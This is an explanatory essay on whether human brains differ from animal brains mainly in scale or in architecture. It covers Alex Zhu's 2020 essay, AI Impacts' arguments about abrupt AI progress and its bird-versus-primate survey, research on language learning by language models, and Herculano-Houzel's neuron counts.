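# How special are human brains among animal brains? The 2020 essay, AI Impacts' research and the argument about AI takeoff

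## Before 2020: AI Impacts on apes, birds and abrupt progress in AI

No other species writes books, does physics or builds cities, yet a human brain has the same main parts as a monkey's, including the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain that is central to perception, planning and language. In *How special are human brains among animal brains?* (2020), Alex Zhu asked whether human brains are essentially more complex than those of other animals, or whether most human thinking is a scaled-up version of what simpler animals already do. Zhu posted the essay on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, had worked on the same question in 2018 and 2019.

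The scale explanation is that human abilities come mainly from having more of what other brains have, such as neurons (nerve cells). The competing architecture explanation is that they come mainly from a difference in how the brain's parts fit together or how the brain learns. Both can be partly right. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) assumes that both kinds of change contributed to higher intelligence and treats how much each contributed as the open question.

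People who forecast AI care how special human brains are because the answer might have implications for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Discussions of takeoff usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft, or slow, takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, and a hard, or fast, takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. It also includes an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that small improvements to a mind may have very large effects, because humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite a small genetic difference. If that holds for machines, an AI project could go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little warning.

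### Two arguments from human evolution

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published on 23 February 2018, lists eleven arguments for expecting abrupt progress near AGI, with replies to each. AI Impacts calls abrupt progress a discontinuity, meaning one advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For instance, the group found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years in one record of the strength of chess programs. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technology overall. AI Impacts had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and it used this low base rate as the starting point for AI.

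AI takeoff could be fast without a discontinuity. If AI systems helped improve AI systems, progress could become very fast even if each step was only a little quicker than the one before. AI Impacts therefore lists discontinuity and feedback as separate questions about takeoff speed.

One of the eleven arguments is called "hominid variation". Humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than other hominids (the great apes and the extinct relatives of humans), although little evolutionary time separates them. Small evolutionary changes near the human level therefore seem to have brought enormous gains, and AI research might reach a similar point. The argument works equally well under the scale explanation and the architecture explanation, since it depends only on small changes having brought a large gain.

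AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are good at. It selected for short-term physical and social success, and by that standard it is quite unclear whether humans outdo earlier hominids by more than those hominids outdid less capable animals. A sudden rise in abilities that evolution was not selecting for is poor evidence about whether AI abilities, which engineers deliberately work to improve, will rise suddenly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes and disputes a version of this argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

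As AI Impacts stated, the reply implies that a process that did select for human-like success could have produced human-like but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. No living animal fits this description, and AI Impacts gave no separate reason to think such a creature is possible. If it isn't, the reply is much weaker.

AI Impacts also doubted that human success reflects the intelligence of individuals. Language and similar innovations may have made human groups vastly more intelligent without doing the same for each member. Cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations, would then explain much of human success, and comparing achievements would overstate the gap between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what allowed humans to acquire language. A small change in the individual brain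 is an obvious candidate.

"Brain scaling", another argument on the list, uses the scale explanation to forecast AI progress. If size is the main relevant difference between human brains and those of other hominids, then a moderate increase in size produced a very large increase in impressive behaviour, and AI developers who add computing hardware should see outsized gains as well. Differences among people seem to support this. Brain size correlates with intelligence, and fairly small differences in intelligence appear to go with large differences in some skills, such as devising new theories in physics, though AI Impacts described the evidence for this last link as anecdotal.

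Here the group repeated its point about what evolution selected for and added an economic one. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of AGI performance, because they would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement until the end. A discontinuity would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, and AI Impacts saw no particular reason to expect this unless some other discontinuity came first, such as the discovery of a single key algorithm for intelligence. This reasoning assumes that developers recognise the gains early. If they doubted the value of more hardware, they could fail to pursue those gains for years.

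The architecture explanation is relevant to the exception for a key algorithm. If human brains depend on some simple trick of organisation that AI systems lack, researchers could discover it when there was already plenty of hardware to run it, and performance could jump. AI Impacts rated this argument as weak too, because people have invented many simple things and discontinuities have been rare. Still, on the group's own reasoning, a sudden jump is more plausible under the architecture explanation than under the scale explanation. Steep returns to scale would make AI improve quickly as spending rose, but developers can raise spending gradually.

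None of the eleven arguments convinced AI Impacts that AI is more prone to large discontinuities than other technologies, but it noted that many thinkers disagreed and considered the question open. Katja Grace (2018), who had started the collection, introduced it in *Will AI see sudden progress?* a day later. She found none of the arguments "that compelling yet", but concluded that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave substantial probability to a sudden takeoff.

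The group did say what could change its mind about the two arguments from evolution. It named three matters for research:

- whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and whether evolution could have been selecting for those measures, perhaps indirectly;
- how far better individual cognition accounts for human success over apes, compared with the new ability to share innovations across a population;
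- how human brain size relates, in numbers, to intelligence or to particular important skills.

### Why birds can test the architecture explanation

A year later AI Impacts studied the relation between brains and intelligence by looking at birds. Human brains are larger than ape brains and may also be organised differently, so comparing humans with apes cannot easily show which difference explains the gap in intelligence. A cleaner test would compare animals with similar neuron counts but different brain architectures. According to AI Impacts, birds are the only living animals whose brains differ in design from those of primates but have as many neurons as some primates do.

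The lineages of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Most of the mammalian cerebral cortex is neocortex, which has six layers, with neurons in vertical columns that run through them. Birds have a pallium in the corresponding place, with neurons in clusters. Anatomists long took this as a sign that birds were at a more primitive stage of brain evolution. McCaslin (2019) recounts in *Primates vs birds* that anatomists have since realised the pallium is a form of cortex that evolved independently and seems to control the same areas of behaviour.

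Bird brains are small, but their neurons are also small and tightly packed, probably because flight penalises weight. *Bird brains* cites one set of counts in which songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Primates add neurons more efficiently than other mammals do as brain size increases, but a large parrot can still have as many neurons as a small monkey.

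If primates proved much more capable than birds with the same number of neurons, good brain designs would seem hard to find, and the evolution of intelligence would have depended more on design than on the supply of neurons or energy. If primates and birds proved equally capable, that would show that at least two designs work. More speculatively, it might suggest that workable designs are fairly easy to find once an animal has enough neurons.

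However, the two designs differ less than they appear to in cross-section. The pyramidal cell, the most abundant type of neuron in the mammalian cortex, is also common in the pallium, and birds and mammals both inherited it from an early vertebrate ancestor. The *NSF Workshop Report* also cites evidence of some layers and columns in the parts of the pallium that process sensory information. So a tie would count against the idea that intelligence depends on a six-layered cortex, but we would learn much less from it about finer features of brain circuits, which birds and primates may share.

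### The survey of February 2019

Tegan McCaslin, who did the research and wrote it up for AI Impacts, chose two monkeys and two parrots. In each pair, the animal with the larger brain had about twice as many neurons as the other.

| Animal | Group | Neurons in the whole brain | Brain mass in small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | Primate | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g |
| Blue and yellow macaw | Bird | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g |
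| Owl monkey | Primate | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g |
| Grey parrot | Bird | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g |

Testing two sizes of each kind was more informative than testing a single matched pair. For example, if the owl monkey had beaten both parrots, that would have been stronger evidence of a superior architecture than beating the grey parrot alone. A doubling is a modest difference, a little smaller than the threefold gap between chimpanzees and humans. In AI Impacts' analysis of laboratory tests on primates, it was about the smallest gap that reliably went with a difference in measured intelligence.

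Few laboratory tasks allow a direct comparison of birds with primates, so McCaslin compared their behaviour in the wild instead, using English-language journal articles on each animal's genus (its group of closely related species). McCaslin left out anything that involved training or interaction with humans, summarised the rest by domain of behaviour, and where possible removed clues to whether the animal was a bird or a primate. Participants did not learn the animals' brain sizes either. They scored how cognitively complex each animal's behaviour seemed relative to that of the other animals in the same domain. Then they rated each domain from one to five for how much evidence about intelligence it contained. These ratings were used to weight the scores, so domains that participants considered more informative counted for more.

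A first version of the questionnaire, with eight domains, went to twelve workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to a panel of six. McCaslin then condensed it to four domains: tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social dynamics, and care of young. Of the 104 workers who took this version, 77 understood the instructions well enough to stay in the analysis. They and the six panel members make up the 83 participants AI Impacts reported. The panel included Grace, Christiano and McCaslin, who had prepared the descriptions and so can hardly have judged them blind.

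With the weights applied, the two animals with more neurons outscored the two with fewer, and neither birds nor primates scored higher as a group. The panel had ranked the squirrel monkey first, with the macaw close behind, and the owl monkey last. Tool use, which the workers considered the most informative domain, mainly determined their result. The squirrel monkey and the macaw scored almost the same on tool use, and each beat the smaller-brained animal in its own group by more than three and a half points.

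The pattern does not hold in the other domains. Workers rated the birds slightly higher on social dynamics. They rated the monkeys higher on navigation and shelter, where the owl monkey scored best of the four and the macaw worst. Ratings for care of young did not differ significantly, and that comparison left out the owl monkey because McCaslin had found too little information about it. When monkeys are compared only with monkeys and parrots only with parrots, tool use is the only domain where having twice the neurons went with a statistically significant difference.

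The comparison therefore depends heavily on tool use, where the evidence is weak. McCaslin found no reports of tool use in the wild for the smaller-brained monkey or parrot, and followed the convention of treating it as absent until someone observes it. Participants were therefore comparing a description of tool use with its absence, which AI Impacts acknowledged may have inflated the gap. Grey parrots can use tools in captivity. Both smaller-brained animals are also warier of unfamiliar objects, so they may have fewer chances to discover uses for them. Limited research could explain only part of the lack of reports. Field researchers had studied squirrel monkeys much more than either animal, but macaws had received no more attention, and there were still reports of them using tools.

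McCaslin also did not check the method against animals whose ranking is already known, such as humans and chimpanzees, although AI Impacts proposed this as a next step. The evidence for the method was indirect. People's ratings of other people's intelligence correlate with test scores, at about 0.6 for spouses and 0.3 for acquaintances. Among primates, reports of clever behaviour in the wild correlate at 0.7 with performance in the laboratory. Neither finding concerns non-experts who read short summaries about unfamiliar species. The summaries were also uneven. Much of the material on the grey parrot's genus came from two works by one author, and ornithologists had paid less attention to vocal communication than primatologists had.

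AI Impacts rightly concluded only that the data did not support the view that one tissue architecture is greatly superior, and that they weakly supported the view that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. The group also pointed out that no bird brain has more neurons than the smaller primate brains. Flight may be the reason, or a bird-type architecture may stop working well at larger sizes. Similar abilities at three billion neurons cannot show which explanation is right, and human brains have far more neurons than that.

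### How McCaslin and Alexander read the result

In the blog post that accompanied the survey, McCaslin was pleased that a crowd of non-experts had agreed at all. But McCaslin cautioned that even certainty that macaws and squirrel monkeys are smarter than grey parrots and owl monkeys would not be a "knock-down argument" that many brain designs are feasible, or that birds and primates benefit equally from each neuron. McCaslin thought the result was mostly evidence against the old belief that primates are exceptional. The post ends with a bolder claim, that evolution seems to have gained a lot from simply adding neurons rather than fine-tuning brains of a given size, but four animals are weak evidence for it.

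The blogger Scott Alexander went further a month later in *Neurons And Intelligence*, a post on Slate Star Codex. Alexander took the survey to suggest that the difference between the mammalian cortex and the bird pallium does not matter much, and proposed that the number of cortical neurons may be one of the most important biological foundations of intelligence. This would explain why elephants are not smarter than people. Elephants have more neurons in total, but most are in the cerebellum, a densely packed region that scientists long associated with controlling movement. Alexander's figures for the cortex were five billion neurons in elephants and 15 billion in humans.

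Alexander did not address a problem with moving from the whole brain to the cortex. McCaslin had matched the animals on neurons in the whole brain. Birds have most of their neurons in the forebrain, chiefly the pallium, while mammals have a large share in the cerebellum. Each parrot therefore probably had more neurons in its pallium than the matching monkey had in its cortex. If these are the neurons that matter for intelligence, the parrots should have scored higher than the monkeys, but they scored about the same. Perhaps each neuron contributes more in the monkey cortex, which would favour the architecture explanation, or perhaps neurons in the cerebellum contribute to thought. Given how noisy the scores were, the most likely explanation is that the survey was too coarse to detect the difference.

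Alexander did raise the problem of pilot whales. One study gave them about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure. Alexander wondered about slow nerve signals or a mistaken count, then made a joke of it. A review by Dicke and Roth, which Alexander quoted, argues that whales and elephants have a thin cortex, loosely packed neurons and slow nerve fibres, all of which limit how much information their brains can process. That may well be correct, but it would mean that neuron count alone doesn't determine intelligence. Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, again ties intelligence to the number of cortical neurons and adds that AI models with more artificial neurons also perform better.

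Alexander's 2019 post drew two lessons for AI. The first was that researchers have no particular reason to imitate the columns of the primate cortex. The second was that if AI systems ever work the way animal brains do, their abilities may grow roughly in proportion to computing power, which Alexander expected to increase tenfold every five to twelve years. The survey modestly supports the first lesson but not the second, because two neuron counts and an unvalidated scale are too little to show how ability grows with the number of neurons. The argument about takeoff depends on that relationship. Proportional growth would even be evidence against "brain scaling", which depends on gains much larger than the increase in hardware.

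## April 2020: Alex Zhu's essay and the objections to it

Zhu posted *How special are human brains among animal brains?* on 1 April 2020 as the first topic in a planned series on AGI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the series introduction, *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines*, Zhu described three years of asking people for their views and listed eight questions, mostly about brains, whose answers seemed to drive those forecasts. Zhu, an entrepreneur, claimed no expertise in any of the eight and warned readers to expect mistakes. Zhu thanked many people for conversations, including Grace, McCaslin and Christiano, but AI Impacts (2020) did not list the essay among its work that year.

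Zhu wanted to list considerations rather than make a complete case, and asked readers to add their own and point out errors. Many did, and their comments are often as useful as the essay.

### The jump that came with language

Zhu argued that human intellect went through a phase transition, a sudden change of state like water freezing, when people mastered language. Language let individuals form and express thoughts of any complexity, because a finite number of words can be combined in unlimited ways. It also made cumulative culture possible for the species.

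Zhu also suggested that human conscious experience may have emerged from language. As evidence, Zhu cited a passage by Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and began learning language at six. Keller remembered the time before that as a blank, without will or intellect, and wrote that she began to think when she learned the words "I" and "me".

Readers thought this relied heavily on one person's memory. One knew of several people who felt they had not really been conscious before a certain age, so Keller's age might explain the change. Another mentioned Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language at 27, but Ildefonso could say only that he no longer remembered how he had thought before. A third thought Keller had been conscious all along and had lacked only a concept of herself. Zhu replied that the claim was only that much of the experience that seems uniquely human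 might stem from language. The rest of the argument does not depend on Keller's account, and an adult's recollection is poor evidence of what a mind without words is like.

The objection about culture matters more. One reader cited a review of *The Secret of Our Success*, a book that credits human dominance to cumulative culture and people's ability to learn it. That ability is broader than language, since people can learn to make a tool by watching. Zhu agreed and wished he had given culture more prominence.

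Another reader attributed complex culture to large, dense populations and doubted that it is a property of individual humans. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. The reader wrote that ten thousand years later, its very small population had lost most of the sophisticated tools that mainlanders had. If population size matters that much, brains explain even less of the gap between people and other animals than Zhu thought. That would support Zhu's conclusion but weaken the claim that language made the difference.

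### Humans without language

Proving theorems, composing symphonies and going into space all depended on culture that came after farming, so Zhu judged the human brain by what hunter-gatherers could do. Zhu then split the problem into how complex the capacity for language is and how complex a brain like ours would be without it. Zhu used Neanderthals as a stand-in for humans without full language, because they were similar enough to modern humans to interbreed with them and may not have mastered language in the same way. Zhu considered the evidence about their language weak, but wanted only an illustration.

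Zhu saw no particular reason to think that Neanderthals could do anything qualitatively more impressive than chimpanzees, crows and dolphins. In one experiment, only a chimpanzee called Belle knew where food was hidden. When another chimpanzee, Rock, began taking it, Belle sat on the food until he moved away. Rock then learned to walk off as if uninterested and turn around just as Belle uncovered it. Crows have dropped pebbles into water to raise its level, and researchers compared their understanding of displacement to that of children aged five to seven. Trainers gave a dolphin called Kelly a fish for each piece of litter, and Kelly reportedly hid large pieces under a rock and tore off small ones to trade, though Zhu warned that the sources for this story might be unreliable.

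One reader rightly called this a cursory treatment of a complicated and contentious subject. The examples suggest that some animals deceive, plan and reason about causes, but they do not show that Neanderthals could do no more, and none comes close to making a Neanderthal toolkit. The stand-in also fails if Neanderthals did have language. The reader who mentioned Tasmania thought Neanderthal tools had stayed simple because Neanderthal populations were small and repeatedly collapsed. If so, the tools are weak evidence about Neanderthal brains.

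Long chains of abstract reasoning still seem to be beyond all other animals. Zhu answered that they are beyond many people too. The physicist Hans Bethe said that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann "indicated a new species", yet the genes that build different people's brains are almost identical by evolutionary standards. If brains of one design can differ so much that they seem different in kind, the gap between humans and animals might also be a matter of scale.

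This shows that a gap can look qualitative without a new design causing it. But Zhu had no evidence that von Neumann's brain differed from other people's in scale, by neuron count or any other measure. Small differences in his brain's wiring would fit the case just as well. One reader supplied more direct evidence, Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts in different species, which Zhu agreed was relevant.

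### Whether scaling up is ever free

A commenter objected that Zhu poses a false choice between more complex brains and scaled-up ones, because scaling up itself adds complexity. Software engineers serving 1,000 times more users usually have to make quite a few changes just to keep the existing parts working, and a much larger brain could need similar changes.

Zhu accepted this but considered such complexity mundane. It is fair, though a little glib, to call the human brain a scaled-up mouse brain if the differences between them resemble the work of serving 1,000 times more users, but not if they resemble the work of building 1,000 new services.

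The commenter answered that what counts as mundane depends on who or what does the scaling. Engineers understand how the parts of their systems fit together and can rearrange them at will, whereas training can only adjust a neural network gradually, and the network has to keep working after every adjustment. Suppose the left half of a network does one computation and the right half another. An engineer could easily swap them, but making the swap through training would be very laborious, even if it were a crucial step towards a larger system. Developers usually avoid the problem by training the bigger network from scratch.

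Zhu's distinction is useful because it turns the choice between the scale and architecture explanations into a question about what kind of changes a bigger brain needed. The commenter's point about gradual change also applies to evolution, because every intermediate animal has to survive. Humans and other apes diverged recently in evolutionary terms, which is some reason to think that the changes were modest, but a small change in organisation could still have had large effects.

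### Whether language needs special machinery

If language requires elaborate machinery of its own, human brains are special even if they otherwise differ from animal brains only in scale. Zhu found it plausible that language requires such machinery but thought the case for it weak. Washoe the chimpanzee, Koko the gorilla and Alex the parrot had learned simple symbolic communication that their species never evolved to use, so general learning seems to be enough for very simple language. Animals fail to learn the harder parts, but so do feral children, so the animals' critical periods, the early years when language is easiest to learn, may just be too short. One reader doubted that critical periods are so strict, given how well Keller wrote after starting at six.

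The evidence from Koko is shaky. Koko's trainer reported in National Geographic (1978) that after six years of lessons the gorilla joked, argued and lied in sign language, though the trainer conceded that lying is difficult to prove. A commenter on Zhu's essay objected that the handlers had never released their raw data or let outsiders interact with Koko. The famous examples could reflect selective reporting, wishful thinking or unintentional cues from the handlers. Another commenter pointed to Washoe and Kanzi, a bonobo, but admitted that neither was very good at language by human standards.

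Language Log's *The (Non-) Evolution of language* raises a problem that remains even if Koko understood everything her trainer said she did. If apes are so ready to learn, it is odd that they need thousands of hours of expert training, and odder that they have not gone further in developing symbols among themselves. Trained animals show that general learning can account for a small part of language ability, but Zhu's argument requires it to account for most of it.

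Zhu's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, with no grammar built in. Zhu quoted its continuation of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The prose is fluent, but the unicorns have four horns, and the passage is labeled as having taken ten tries.

### What language models since GPT-2 add

Later models have shown that a general learning method can acquire human grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pairs involve rules that linguists have long thought too rare in everyday speech for children to learn from examples alone. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in all nine parts of the test.

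Some linguists reply that a system trained on strings of words can learn only statistics about strings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds. They also cite experiments in which researchers examined and altered the internal states of language models and found that the models represent the nested structure of sentences.

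A more serious objection is the amount of data the models need. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) calls them "useless for linguistics", partly because they need vast amounts of text while human language grows from very little input. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) says that children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, and that standard models train on thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more. A defender of the architecture explanation can reply that humans are born with a head start and that models use more data to make up for lacking it.

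Researchers have tested this by training models on about as much language as a child hears. Yang and colleagues used between 10 and 50 million words, roughly what children hear between the ages of three and five, and removed the sentences that directly illustrate the rules being tested. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, still beat chance on all four groups of rules after 10 million words, so they learned something from indirect evidence.

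The transformers learned very little about some grammatical rules. To turn "The man who can read will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will", although "can" comes first. Children do this consistently from about age four and a half. The transformers scored 56% on such questions after training on 10 million words and 54% after 50 million, while guessing would score 50%. The researchers then tried giving the models a head start, for example by steering their attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence or by limiting their memory early in training. This improved their grammar in general but did not consistently help with the difficult rules.

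Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, found a similar shortfall across many studies. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 86% on a broad grammar test, against roughly 90% for individual people, and models did much worse on the rare rules. Most of the models were also trained on the same text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues conclude that studies of such models have not settled whether language can be learned without inborn, language-specific biases. Grammar may also be easier for models to learn than meaning. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between six months and three years of age. More data improved the models' grammar acceptably but did less for their grasp of meaning and of facts about the world.

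These results support Zhu's claim that language does not strictly require machinery built for it, but they do not show that any learner can acquire language. Yang and colleagues also trained much simpler models, which predict each word from the previous four, and these failed to generalise across the rules even with 100 million words. How a system learns therefore matters a great deal, even when nothing in its design is specific to language, so the architecture explanation remains possible. GPT-2 was evidence against a dedicated language organ, but it could not show that humans and chimpanzees learn in the same way.

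Language models also cannot show how brains evolved. Suzuki and Sugawara distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually did, and they consider current models much closer to the first. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, likewise concludes that progress in language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how human minds process language. Models learn from text written by people who already had language and thousands of years of culture, whereas the first speakers had nobody to learn language from.

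### Why no other species has language

If language is not especially hard to acquire, other animals might be expected to have it. Zhu offered three possible reasons why they don't:

- The first species to master language probably becomes dominant very quickly. Humans took up farming within 50,000 years of first behaving in recognisably modern ways. Since only one species can dominate at a time, we should expect to see only one with language, and we happen to be it.
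- Language may be viable only above a threshold of general intelligence that humans alone have crossed.
- Language may need an unusual degree of trust. Words cost nothing to produce, so listening to them pays only if speakers are mostly honest.

Most of the debate was about the "first species" argument. One commenter asked why no animal has even partial language, such as a few sentence templates with interchangeable words. That would be enough to say that there is a lion behind a tree, or that the green berries are safe and the red ones are not. Zhu's best guess was that a species with a little language always masters it quickly and takes over. The commenter thought this was clearly false of birds, small mammals and short-lived animals, and seems to be right. Human dominance might explain why no rival species has language, but it wouldn't explain why songbirds have none, since they would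 not be rivals even if they could talk.

Another reader doubted that humans would suppress a second species with language, since people are delighted when animals seem to talk. Someone replied that the relevant competition happened much earlier, among closely related human species that wanted the same food and territory. Others pointed out that humans have had language so briefly that a second species acquiring it in the same period would be a coincidence. But as the doubter noted, the second reply assumes that language rarely evolves, an assumption Zhu was trying to avoid.

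Zhu called the argument anthropic, meaning that it accounts for who is able to ask the question. Only a species with language can wonder why it has language, so the fact that language evolved once is little evidence of how easily it evolves. The argument therefore doesn't show that language is easy to evolve. It also doesn't explain why language appeared so late. Animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke, and if language were easy to evolve, the first species to have it should have appeared much sooner. A threshold of general intelligence fits the late date better, because brains would have had to grow first.

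A commenter added an account from the biologist Kevin Laland that is relevant to both trust and partial language. Deliberate teaching is uncommon among animals and is not correlated with intelligence. Ants sometimes teach, for example, while many apes do not. Clever pupils are easier to teach but better at learning without help, so teaching them gains little. Humans are an exception, perhaps because of their long childhood. If language began as a way of teaching relatives, speakers had good reason to be honest.

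Laland also argues that more accurate copying brings little benefit at first, because errors compound. If each learner keeps 90% of what the teacher knew, about 35% of the original knowledge survives ten handovers. At 99%, about 90% survives. This kind of threshold effect, where a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in results, may explain why no species has stopped halfway to language, though the commenter was fairly uncertain about it.

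Zhu concluded that most of what sets humans apart comes from language or scale, that the mechanisms behind language are not particularly unique or hard to acquire, and that there is little reason to think human brains have much more innate complexity than those of other animals. The second claim is the weakest, since apes stall early in learning language and language models need far more words than children do. One reader warned that even if Zhu is right about brains, how special they are is a separate question from how much architecture matters for AI.

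## Scale or structure: what studies of brains show

The neuron counts that a commenter recommended to Zhu come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. In Rio de Janeiro in 2003, she began looking for a cheap way to count brain cells. Textbooks commonly put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. As she recalled in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), most of the senior neuroscientists she surveyed in 2007 thought someone had already established the number, but none could name the original source.

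### How to count neurons

The usual way to count the cells in a brain was to cut the tissue into very thin slices, count the cells in some of them under a microscope and estimate the total from those counts. This was slow, and it gave the wrong answer if cells were more or less densely packed in the chosen slices than in the rest of the brain. Herculano-Houzel's method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids this problem by breaking the brain down into a uniform liquid.

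According to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, she hardened the tissue in formaldehyde and mashed it with detergent, which broke up the cells but left their nuclei whole. Each neuron has one nucleus, so she could count the nuclei in a small drop and scale up to the full volume of liquid. One dye made all the nuclei visible, and a second, which binds to proteins specific to nerve cells, showed which came from neurons. A rat brain had about 200 million neurons.

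The method destroys every connection between neurons, so a human brain could match other primate brains in these counts and still have a different architecture.

### The rules for rodents and primates

A neuronal scaling rule describes how the number of neurons grows with brain mass within a group of animals. If M is the mass of the brain and N is the number of neurons in it, Herculano-Houzel found these relationships:

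- in rodents, M is proportional to N^1.550
- in primates, M is proportional to N^1.056

If the exponent were exactly 1, a brain with ten times as many neurons would weigh ten times as much. It weighs about 11 times as much under the primate rule and about 35 times as much under the rodent rule, because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous.

The rodent and primate rules give different neuron counts for a brain of human mass, about 1,500 grams. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a capybara, the largest rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain. A human-sized brain is 20 times as heavy, so under the rodent rule it would have 20^(1/1.550), or about 6.9, times as many neurons, which is about 11 billion. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain. A human-sized brain is about 29 times as heavy, so under the primate rule it would have 29^(1/1.056), or about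 24, times as many neurons, which is about 89 billion. Herculano-Houzel's own calculation uses the trend for each whole group and gives 12 billion and 93 billion. Real human brains averaged 86 billion, about 7% below her primate figure.

The match is worse in the cerebral cortex. The primate rules predict 25 billion neurons there, but humans have about 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel called this slightly below expectations, although the shortfall is more than a third. The total for the whole brain is still close to the prediction because most human neurons, 69 billion, are in the cerebellum, where the count matches or slightly exceeds the prediction.

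These counts also weakened an older argument that human brains are exceptional. Human brains are about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our body size, and many scientists took this ratio as a measure of intelligence. But capuchins have a higher ratio than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel suggested that great apes have unusually large bodies, rather than humans having unusually large brains.

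Not everyone accepts the primate rule. Robert Barton, an anthropologist at Durham University, told SAPIENS that primates clearly pack their neurons more densely than other mammals do, but that he wanted more data before believing that they also add neurons at a faster rate as brains grow. Herculano-Houzel had studied only about a dozen of the several hundred primate species.

Jon Kaas, a brain scientist who often works with her, thinks primates and rodents adapted differently to the longer distances signals must travel in a bigger brain. Rodents seem to have grown longer and thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. An agouti has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue that contains the long-distance axons. A capuchin has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white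 matter. Kaas suggests that in primates perhaps 1% of neurons handle most long-distance communication, while the others connect mainly with their neighbours.

This arrangement would also have helped primates divide the cortex into more specialised areas. Galagos have around 100 areas, macaques about 270 and humans around 360, whereas rodents of every size have roughly 40. So a human brain can follow the primate rule and still have many areas that a monkey brain lacks, because primate brains add areas as they get bigger. Zhu could reasonably call this complexity mundane if the same growth process produced all the areas. But some of them handle language, and we can't tell from neuron counts whether those work in a new way.

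### Elephants and whales

Herculano-Houzel's counts support Alexander's point that elephants have more neurons than humans in total but fewer in the cortex. The table compares humans with three other large-brained animals. The chimpanzee total is a prediction from Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), and the chimpanzee cortex figure is 20–25% of that total, the share she found in most mammals.

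| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | Counts |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | about 6–7 billion | Predictions |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Count of one adult male |
| False killer whale | 21 or 212 billion | 3 or 55 billion | Predictions from the rodent and primate rules |

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of the elephant's neurons in its cerebellum. Mammals typically have about four neurons there for each one in the cortex, but the elephant had almost 45. The extra neurons may process information from the trunk or from the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons, because its neurons are large and thinly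 spread. Its grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies, has 3,661 neurons per milligram, compared with 21,450 in humans.

Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal, and had proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum correlates best with cognitive ability. Elephants turned out to have far more neurons than humans by both measures, so the theory shifted to the number in the cortex alone, the only count that still put humans ahead. There are good reasons to focus on the cortex, but a measure chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

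Whales could still be an exception to the cortical version. With no whole-brain count available, Herculano-Houzel used each rule to estimate the number of neurons in the brain of the false killer whale, a large dolphin. She favoured the lower estimates because whale cortex has few neurons for its volume. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, later supported her choice by finding few neurons in the highly folded cortex of hoofed mammals related to whales. But such predictions can be far off. The rodent rule predicted 3 billion neurons in an African elephant's cortex, within a factor of two of the later count, but only 21 billion in its cerebellum, where researchers found 251 billion.

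Direct estimates for whales differ too. An older figure of about 11 billion cortical neurons in the false killer whale came from multiplying the volume of the cortex by the neuron density in a few places, and those places may not be typical. The figure of 37 billion for pilot whales, which puzzled Alexander, came from stereology, a systematic count of cells in sampled slices. A commenter on Zhu's essay noted that a slice-based method had given three times as many neurons for false killer whales as the isotropic fractionator.

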